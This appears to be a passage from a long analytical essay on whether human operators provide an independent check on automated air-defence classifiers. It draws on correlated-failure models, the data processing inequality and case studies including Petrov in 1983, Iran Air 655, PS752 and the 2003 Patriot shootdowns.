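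Redundancy still reduced failures in the experiment. Single programs failed in 0.0007 of cases on average, while groups of three voting by majority failed in 0.00004, about seventeen times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been roughly 0.000001. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. An average benefit is therefore weak evidence about any particular crew and classifier.

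Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students still criticized it for years. They said the experiment had a "casual programming process," used classroom programmers, set too small a problem and included too little testing, and they argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Their own study of six programs found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

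In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued against counting identical faults, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They wrote that the UCLA papers gave no failure rates for the six programs and did not test independence. A NASA-led experiment with twenty programs, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test independence and, according to the reply, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

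Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but their argument seems the stronger one in this exchange. A more careful process may well reduce joint failures, but its advocates would have to measure the reduction. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. An operator's rate of wrong consent is probably far higher than the failure rates they had in mind, and so easier to measure.

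N-version programming used to be rare because of its cost. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Several classifiers could still all fail on the same aircraft, even if they were cheap enough for a developer to use in place of the operator's check.

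### Checkers with different weaknesses

A person and a classifier differ far more than two student programs do, so the Eckhardt and Lee model may be too pessimistic for consent. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends it to checkers produced by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the two difficulty functions, then

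P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one checker tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than independent checkers with the same error rates would.

The earlier example can be changed to show this. Suppose 1 percent of friendly aircraft are hard only for the software and a different 1 percent are hard only for the operator. Each still errs with probability 0.5 on its own hard cases and 0.001 on everything else, so the average error rates remain 0.00599. The probability of joint failure is now

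2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000011,

less than a third of the independent estimate. Per million friendly aircraft, that means 11 wrong attacks instead of 36. When both checkers found the same aircraft hard, the figure was about 2,500. There is much more to lose from shared weaknesses than to gain from opposite ones, because independence already leaves so few joint failures to remove.

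Real examples of negative correlation are scarce. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from a separate experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. But they think it reasonable to expect different methods to have at least somewhat different weaknesses. This supports treating an operator as more independent than a second copy of the classifier, but not as fully independent.

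The most accurate operator is therefore not always the best check. Someone who misjudges 5 percent of friendly aircraft but approves only 5 percent of wrong recommendations prevents more wrong attacks than someone who misjudges 1 percent of friendly aircraft but approves 30 percent of wrong recommendations. The wrong-consent rate can't be the only criterion, though, because an operator who refuses every recommendation has a rate of zero but lets every real missile through.

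### When the checker sees the answer first

The models for separate programs assume that one checker's answer does not affect the other's, but an operator usually sees the machine's recommendation before deciding. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) adapts the models to this situation, using the example of a specialist who reads breast X-rays with a computer tool that marks suspicious areas. It gives the specialist two failure rates for each class of case, one for when the tool succeeds and one for when it fails.

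Their illustrative numbers show how misleading an average can be. In the 90 percent of cancers that are easy, the tool misses 7 percent, and the reader misses 18 percent of those the tool missed and 14 percent of the rest. In the difficult 10 percent, the tool misses 41 percent, and the reader misses 90 percent of those the tool missed and 40 percent of the rest. Overall, the reader misses 19 percent of cancers, but 46 percent of those the tool missed. Cutting the tool's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 percent, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 percent.

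Strigini and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the gap between the two rates. The tool's failure may have influenced the reader, or the class may simply contain some harder cases that defeat both. The same ambiguity arises with consent. Let *q*₀ be the rate at which operators who see no recommendation misjudge the aircraft that the software mislabels. Then

*q* − *h* = (*q*₀ − *h*) + (*q* − *q*₀).

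The first difference comes from shared difficulty and the second from the recommendation's influence on the operator. If *h* is 0.01, *q*₀ is 0.20 and *q* is 0.35, shared difficulty accounts for 0.19 of the gap and influence for 0.15. Hiding the recommendation until the operator has made a judgment could remove only the part due to influence.

These rates may change when the software changes. Strigini and colleagues suggest that readers might unconsciously become less attentive as a tool becomes more dependable. Suppose a new classifier makes a tenth as many wrong recommendations, but operators trust it so much that their wrong-consent rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Wrong attacks then fall only by half.

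## Can an operator looking at the same picture know more than the algorithm?

An operator and a classifier may both mistake an aircraft for a missile because nothing on the display distinguishes the two. In that case, more care or better training will not help the operator. A skeptic could also argue that a person shown only the software's data can never add anything to its recommendation. Part of that argument is a mathematical theorem, but the rest depends on what the software does with its data and what operators know from elsewhere.

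### The argument

The argument assumes that the sensor picture is the operator's only evidence about the target. The target's true identity can then affect the operator's answer only by affecting the picture. If a friendly jet and a missile produce the same picture, the operator has no reason to treat them differently.

The theorem that applies here is the data processing inequality. Let *T* be the true identity of the target, *S* the sensor picture and *A* the operator's answer. If *A* depends on *T* only through *S*, then

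*I*(*T*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the operator's answer cannot carry more information about the target than the picture does. Studying the picture for longer can bring out information that was already there, but cannot create any.

Suppose 100 tracks look identical on the display, but 80 are missiles and 20 are friendly jets. An operator who approves all 100 recommendations to attack will attack all 20 jets. One who approves half at random will attack about 10 jets but also let about 40 missiles through. An operator who relies only on the display has no way to spare the jets at a higher rate than the missiles.

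The argument so far is sound, but it shows that the operator is useless only if the software has already extracted everything the picture contains. That premise is often false. The inequality applies to the software too, and a recommendation usually carries less information than the picture because the software has reduced a track's speed, altitude, course and IFF replies to a single label.

Suppose the algorithm considers only the angle of a dive and so can't distinguish the 100 tracks, but the display also gives their speeds. Of the 75 fast tracks, 72 are missiles and 3 are jets. Of the 25 slow ones, 8 are missiles and 17 are jets. An operator who approves attacks only on the fast tracks will hit 3 of the 20 jets, a wrong-consent rate of 0.15, and let 8 missiles through. An operator who refused at random and had the same wrong-consent rate would let about 68 through. The first operator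 knows more than the algorithm because he uses the speeds, even though both had the same picture.

### Which errors an operator can correct

How much an operator can add depends on what they have to go on besides the software's label.

| What the operator uses | Errors the operator can correct |
|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | None |
| The sensor data behind the recommendation | Errors of inference, in which the data were adequate but the software drew the wrong conclusion |
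| Knowledge from outside the sensor picture | Errors of the sensor, in which the data were false or missing, and some errors of inference |

Suppose the software has labeled a friendly jet a missile. An operator who sees only a red symbol can refuse to fire, but has no more reason to refuse here than at any other red symbol. If the display also shows the jet flying at half the speed of the enemy's slowest missile, the operator can correct the software's inference. But if the radar has measured the speed wrongly, or the jet's transponder has failed and does not answer the IFF challenge, the operator sees the same false or incomplete evidence that the software used. An operator who has heard over the radio that a jet is returning with a dead transponder can still identify the jet correctly.

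The table describes what the operator uses, which may be much less than the console offers. A Patriot operator who glances at the color of a symbol and approves is relying on the recommendation alone, even if the altitude and speed are also on the screen. Displaying the data allows an operator to correct errors of inference, but only if the operator has time to read them.

### What operators know besides the display

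Operators have outside knowledge, so the premise that they have none is false if taken literally. They attend intelligence briefings, listen to the radio and know roughly what an enemy attack would look like. Hawley's account of Patriot lists outside information and context among the things operators are supposed to contribute.

Some crews have very little information beyond what the algorithm has. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that air defense systems lacked the communication links and the ability to match one another's tracks that people tended to assume they had. A battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone," with battalion headquarters as its closest contact, and sometimes even that connection was weak. Such a crew may know almost nothing more than the algorithm about a particular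 aircraft on the screen. It would still have general knowledge, such as how many friendly aircraft are flying and how many missiles the enemy is likely to fire.

### The same alarm in light and heavy traffic

General knowledge of this kind can change what an alarm means. Suppose an enemy fires nine missiles, and the software detects 99 percent of missiles and wrongly flags one friendly observation in 100,000. It will raise 8.91 true alarms on average. If there are 41,000 friendly observations, it will also raise 0.41 false ones, so the probability that any given alarm is true is

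8.91 / (8.91 + 0.41) ≈ 0.96.

Nine missiles and 41,000 coalition sorties are the figures that the Defense Science Board gives for the 2003 war. But one sortie can pass several batteries, and the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With one million, the software raises 10 false alarms, and the probability that an alarm is true falls to

8.91 / (8.91 + 10) ≈ 0.47.

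The radar, the software and the display are the same in both calculations. An alarm multiplies the odds that an object is a missile by 0.99/0.00001, or 99,000, whatever the traffic. The odds before the alarm were 9 to 41,000 in the first case and 9 to 1,000,000 in the second. An operator who knows how heavy the traffic is can therefore have good reason to doubt an alarm that another operator, looking at an identical screen, has good reason to believe. (The example is simplified. If the software makes the same mistake every time it observes a particular aircraft, a million observations will not produce ten separate false alarms.)

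An operator who knows the true mix of friendly and hostile objects can make better decisions from the same picture than software designed for a different mix. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the picture contains for a given mix. If the mix changes from hour to hour, knowing the current traffic is also extra evidence, which raises that limit.

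But knowing only the average doesn't help much. If 47 percent of alarms are true, an operator who refuses all of them spares ten friendly aircraft but lets about nine missiles through, and a commander might reasonably prefer to fire. The operator needs to know where or when false alarms are likely. Suppose 900,000 of the million friendly observations occur in a corridor that returning aircraft use and no missiles use. The corridor then produces nine false alarms and no true ones, while everywhere else produces one false alarm and about nine true ones. An operator who refuses every recommendation in the corridor prevents nine of the ten wrong attacks and misses no additional missiles.

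A programmer could put the corridor and the traffic figures into the software, which would then do the same calculation faster and more reliably. The operator's advantage lasts only as long as they know something that the designers left out or that has changed since. Operators probably often have such knowledge in war, but anyone writing a safety case would have to specify what it is.

### Five missiles in 1983

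The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system is a good test of the information argument, although it did not involve consent to fire. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American ballistic missile, quickly followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Air Defense Forces, had to decide whether to confirm the attack to Soviet leaders. He correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* attributes the error to the satellite Cosmos 1382.

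Petrov later said his main reason was the number of missiles, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage large enough to cripple the country, and Russia Matters recounts that he had heard this many times in briefings. The satellites could report five launches, but not how unlikely the United States was to launch only five.

Such evidence can be strong. If, to use invented numbers, one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles and half of all malfunctions would look like this one, then seeing only five missiles cuts the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50. An officer who expected a small opening strike would interpret the same five missiles quite differently.

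Petrov had a second source of evidence. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that another group of specialists had registered no missiles, although they were only a support service. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, while the other two accounts refer to ground-based radar. If it was ground-based radar, the empty screens were weak evidence at first, because such a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite has detected the launch. Petrov appears to have decided less than five minutes after the alert began, going by Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, so his prior knowledge probably mattered more than the radar did.

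Petrov told TIME in 2015 that he had put the chances at 50-50, which is much less certain than the legend suggests. At even odds, his choice must have depended partly on what he thought would follow from each kind of mistake. He was not the only barrier, since an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. His reasoning would also have failed against an enemy who started with five missiles. People remember Petrov because he was right, and we can't tell from his case how often officers in his position would be.

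The Petrov case shows that a person can correct a sensor error that further work on the satellite data might never have revealed. Petrov had minutes to think, and he had correct, relevant knowledge. His briefings would not have helped him if they had described the wrong kind of attack.

### A climbing airliner in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The plane was an Airbus and was climbing, but the cruiser's captain believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward his ship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data.

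The mistake began with an IFF reply. Soon after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield, an operator on the Vincennes picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The code appeared only once. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically. The ship's main radar system recorded only a civilian code for the flight.

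The crew then misread the altitude. The ship's recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily, but in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the sailor relaying track information reported that it was descending, although his own console would have shown the opposite. Three others supported him, though the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view on their own. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking his own readout. The captain was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats, and the large display he relied on could not show altitude in real time. When he fired, the airliner was nine miles away and above 13,000 feet.

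The crew had plenty of outside knowledge, but much of it misled them. They knew Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend. The investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a story reject or misperceive data that contradict it. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains, missed it partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

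Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision, since the aircraft was still unidentified, approaching and not answering warnings. He also gave little weight to the aircraft's position in a civilian air corridor because an attacker might choose a corridor to confuse the ship, which is a fair objection to the corridor rule in the earlier example.

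Even if Crowe was right about the captain's decision, the crew failed as a check on the altitude report. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* adds that another American ship, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. That source is weaker than the official investigation, but its account fits the finding that the data were good enough for a correct answer.

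Aegis had not recommended an attack, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. The case is therefore evidence about *h*, the operators' error rate without a recommendation, and not about the wrong-consent rate, *q*. It also shows that a crew can lose information that the sensors have correctly collected. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which sets only an upper limit on what an operator can learn from a picture.

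### A radar facing the wrong way

In January 2020, an Iranian air defense unit near Tehran acted on a sensor picture that was itself wrong. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq early on January 8 and expected a counterattack. Shortly after 6 a.m., the unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard.

According to Iran AAIB's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021), Iran's official report, the unit had moved about 100 meters before dawn and its operators had failed to realign it with north. Every direction on the display was off by 105 degrees. The airliner was at a bearing of 143 degrees on a course of 309, but the operator saw a target at 250 degrees on a course of 56. Adding 105 to the true figures gives 248 and 54 (414 minus 360), so one rotation explains both errors to within two degrees. An airliner leaving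 Tehran's airport, southeast of the unit, seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

The misalignment was a common-cause failure. A second person at the same console would have seen the same false direction, and a classifier that used those bearings would have worked from the same error. Neither official account describes software recommending the attack, so the case is evidence about how a shared picture affects people, not about how they respond to a recommendation.

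The Canadian government experts behind *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) thought the operator could still have avoided the mistake. The rotation should not have affected the target's apparent speed or vertical movement, so a climbing airliner should still have looked different from an incoming cruise missile, which is what an Iranian general said the operator took it for. But the team did not know how precisely this model of launcher displayed altitude. If the display was precise enough, the operator made an error of inference on top of the sensor's error, and could have corrected it without outside help.

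An operator could have used outside knowledge to detect the rotation. Nine other flights had left the same airport that night, four of them after Iran says the unit moved. Those four should have appeared to come from the wrong direction. Iran's investigators wrote that the unit was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off, which would explain why nobody noticed. The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a unit on high alert had been on standby.

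A list of departures might also have helped. Military authorities had cleared the flight, and a coordination center had its details, but the Canadian team could not establish whether those details reached the unit. An operator who knew that an airliner was taking off could have looked for it to the southeast. If the operator had found nothing there and an unexplained target elsewhere at the same moment, that would have been a reason to suspect the display. Instead, the operator had apparently heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

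The procedure included an outside check, since the operator needed approval from a command center before firing. By Iran's account, he announced the target at 06:14:19, but the message never reached the center. He fired 20 seconds later without an answer, and fired a second missile 30 seconds after that. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict the claim that he lacked approval, but could not confirm that he had tried to call. Either way, the rules required approval, but the launcher could fire without it.

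A developer who claims that operators will catch the sensor's errors should therefore be able to name the outside evidence they will use, such as a flight list, a voice link or a second kind of sensor. The developer also has to show that this evidence will reach operators before they must decide, and that the weapon will not fire if it doesn't arrive.

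## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times the software reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and the weapon fired only after a person had acted. The crew that shot down the Tornado checked the software's report against evidence the software had already used. In the F/A-18 shootdown, an officer gave an order that he did not mean as consent to fire.

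### A Tornado with a dead transponder

The main public source on the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a British board of inquiry's findings. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the jet, and the software labeled the track as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An IFF challenge got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

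The software recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many different missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending toward Ali Al Salem met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a weapon that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had, but broad criteria were likely to cause false alarms at a base where jets had to descend to land.

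A working transponder would have prevented the accident. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during its mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

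Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. Without the suite, the crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working. The late shipment may therefore have weakened two separate checks, which would make it a common-cause failure.

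The wider view was probably more valuable than the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have replied in Mode 1 either. A controller who knew that two Tornados were returning would not have needed a reply from the aircraft.

### One missing reply, counted twice

The crew's IFF challenge was a weak check on the software's classification of the Tornado as a missile, because the two were unlikely to disagree. The software would not have classified the aircraft as a missile if it had received a Mode 4 reply. Any friendly aircraft with that label had therefore already failed to reply, and if its transponder was dead, it would also fail to reply to the crew.

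Some invented numbers show how misleading the second silence can be. Suppose that objects with this flight profile include one missile for every 100 friendly aircraft, that missiles never reply and that 5 of the 100 aircraft have dead transponders. The software flags the missile and those 5 aircraft, so the probability that a flagged object is a missile is 1/6, or about 17 percent. An operator now challenges a flagged object and hears nothing. If he treats this as fresh evidence, he will reason that only 5 percent of the 5 aircraft, or 0.25 of an aircraft, would stay silent a second time. He will then put the probability of a missile at

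1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

But all 5 aircraft stay silent, and the true probability is still 17 percent. The operator has counted one fault twice.

If interference garbled the first reply, a second IFF challenge a few seconds later might succeed, but repeating the challenge is useless against a lasting fault. For aircraft with such a fault, a crew that relies on IFF alone will have a wrong-consent rate of 1. The published summary describes the Patriot crew's actions but not their reasoning. It records only that they fired once the track had met all the classification criteria, so nobody outside the inquiries can tell how much weight they gave to the second unanswered challenge.

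### A minute or ten seconds

The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Hawley (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users. The figures may measure different things, such as the time before the supposed missile arrived and the time left once the crew had understood the alarm. Neither source explains how it reached its figure.

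The difference matters because the board believed the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. With a full minute, the crew could have watched the track for another 20 or 30 seconds and still had time to fire, but ten seconds left time for little more than the IFF challenge. Waiting is a check that needs no new equipment. It relies on the same radar but adds new data, and the track of a jet heading for a runway will eventually stop resembling a missile's.

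Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms or Iraq's particular weapons. A crew that has never practiced recognizing a false alarm will probably approve nearly every recommendation, including the wrong ones. The board did not blame the crew for this and described them as fully trained.

It is not entirely clear that this launch required the crew's consent. According to the British account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic." If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a veto and did not use it.

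### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby.

| Launcher status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch |
| Ready | Launch only if an operator approves | Launch unless an operator stops it |

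The new arrangement was in force when the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting the batteries to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or, in the rush, forgot what it meant.

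The missile was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker on the final approach. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but a Navy F/A-18 was in the area, and the interceptor struck it. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Hawley, in his 2007 report, and the Defense Science Board, in its summary, both wrote that Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but Hawley later gave a more specific account, in which the track was false and the jet was in the wrong place. The Board also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in these incidents.

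If the later version is right, even a perfect method of identifying aircraft might not have helped. An IFF challenge gets no reply whether it is aimed at empty sky or at a real missile. The crew would have needed evidence that nothing was there, such as a second radar that had detected no launch.

### Why standby did not work as an interlock

Commanders wanted to block a launch until someone had looked at the track again and judged it hostile. The standby setting only blocked a launch until a launcher was ready, and a launcher became ready when someone ordered it, whatever the reason and whether or not anyone had rechecked the track.

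The order was also ambiguous because it could mean "prepare" or "fire," depending on a setting in vehicles the director was not in. The director meant "prepare," since readying a weapon normally comes before the decision to fire. In automatic mode, however, readying it was the last human action required for the system to fire. A nuclear weapon's unique signal avoids this ambiguity because it has no routine use.

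The false alarm made the order to ready the launchers more likely. An officer who sees a ballistic missile on the screen has good reason to give that order, and the more cautious he is, the earlier he may give it. Standby protected friendly aircraft less well during a false alarm, when they needed it most, because it could prevent a launch only if the director stayed calm enough to leave the launchers alone while a missile seemed to be approaching.

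In semi-automatic mode, the director could have readied the launchers and still withheld approval to fire, as he thought he could. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast for that mode, so commanders had a reason to avoid it. They could still have used a separate order to release the weapons, or shown the director each battery's mode.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then went much further and withdrew their authority to engage at all, even in self-defense, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. This consent was more independent because the controller worked outside the battery and could use other information. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and Hawley thought the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Patriot made no more launches during the campaign, but there were also no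 more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the campaign did not show how the restriction would have affected missile defense. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board's task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

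The Board blamed the shootdowns on three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defense systems did not share enough information. Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the 41,000 coalition sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft.

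The Board called for "more operator involvement and control," with changes to software, displays and training to support it. It also recommended fixing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors.

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, and Army leaders found this 18 percent rate unacceptable. The two shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 coalition sorties. Neither figure shows how badly the crews performed as a check, because neither is the wrong-consent rate, *q*. The 18 percent is the share of shots that were wrong, and it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 98 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two shootdowns would have made up 2 percent of engagements.

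Calculating *q* requires knowing how many wrong recommendations the crews refused, and there is no public count. If the software made only two wrong recommendations during the war, and both led to shootdowns, then *q* was 1. If it made 20 and the crews stopped 18 of them, *q* was 0.1, and the crews deserve much more credit than they have received. The F/A-18 launch is hard to include in either calculation because nobody consciously approved it.

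### More control, but for whom?

Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the two shootdowns, which began in 2004 after Major General Michael Vane asked how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The study recommended, much as the Defense Science Board did, that soldiers rather than software make the final decisions on firing and that the Army develop more expert crews. But Hawley puts much more weight on expertise than the Board does, because he thinks a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automated in practice, whatever its formal procedure.

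According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. His most important finding for the question of independence is that the Army assumed operators could compensate for this weakness, but never tested that assumption or measured how many classification errors they caught.

The test results did not reach operator training either. Crews kept believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, so they had no reason to be suspicious when it did. Designers and testers had given little explicit attention to which tasks were left for the operators, whether people could perform them, or how this affected the reliability of crew and machine together. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced soldiers to key positions. Its board of inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment,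 and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

The two shootdowns give each side of this argument some support. If the British account of the Tornado case is right, the crew already controlled the decision to fire. Giving them more formal control would have changed little, while a radio link or practice with false alarms might have saved the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, a separate act of approval could well have prevented the shootdown, because the director did not want to fire yet. More operator control therefore seems most useful for preventing launches that nobody intended.

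Hawley has a stake in this dispute. He wrote a working paper in 1992 warning of the dangers of automation in air defense. By his own account, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He concedes that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how often. Still, his diagnosis does not depend on his word alone, because the British board, the Army board and the Defense Science Board all found fault with how Patriot crews had learned to trust the system.

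By 2017 he had become less hopeful about the remedy too. He wrote that people are very bad at monitoring automation for long periods and then intervening correctly, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. He did not conclude that the Army should give up automation. Many ballistic missiles arriving at once could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving each shot, and operators who trust the software too little can also get people killed.

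### The proposed reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to terminate the engagement. The board concluded that there was enough evidence after the launch for him to abort the missile.

Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. An investigator who knows that the interceptor hit an F/A-18 can easily pick out the signs that there was no ballistic missile, but the director had to do so while the interceptor was in the air, in a command climate that encouraged trust in the system. The board's case isn't absurd, since stopping a bad engagement is part of the job and the director's own order had started this one. But he could hardly have known to stop a launch quickly if he did not realize that his order would cause it.

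Elish (2019) names this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading.

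The term only partly fits the tactical director. A mode setting he may not have known about limited his control, and the reprimand would have punished the person nearest to the launch. But the Army's investigators also criticized training, and the Defense Science Board criticized the software, so he did not take all the blame.

Blaming the operator can also distort a safety case. If investigators record a shootdown as one officer's failure to abort, the weapon's developer can replace the officer and keep treating the human check as sound. The developer would have to lower its estimate of how much protection the check provides if investigators instead recorded that the check was unlikely to work.

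### The same errors in a later test

After the war, the Army developed a new Patriot software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems the war had exposed. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, modeled on the combat information center of a Navy cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van should run engagements alone. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to show operators how to question the system's classifications.

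In a 2006 operational test of the new software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent," according to Hawley, whose team took part as evaluators. The conditions included dropped tracks, lost network connections and tracks that the system had matched up wrongly. The crews had completed their scheduled training but had not reached the required level of performance.

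That last fact limits what the test can show. When a poorly prepared crew shoots at a friendly aircraft, an evaluator can't tell how much of the error came from the software and how much from the preparation. Testers also rescripted some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which probably inflated the results. The new software was meant to reduce errors like those of 2003, but the Army's evaluators concluded that the operators who were supposed to catch such errors needed more training to use it than the Army's standard provided.

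Army procedure made this hard to fix. Program managers had to submit a plan for correcting any hardware or software deficiency before the Army would release a system to its units. Nobody had to submit a plan for correcting training deficiencies, and the independent evaluator believed it had no authority to demand one. The Army also classified soldiers' performance in such tests as a support issue rather than part of system performance. The request to release the software mostly left out the human errors, and Hawley describes enormous pressure on his team to go along with it.

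Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents were still occurring in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

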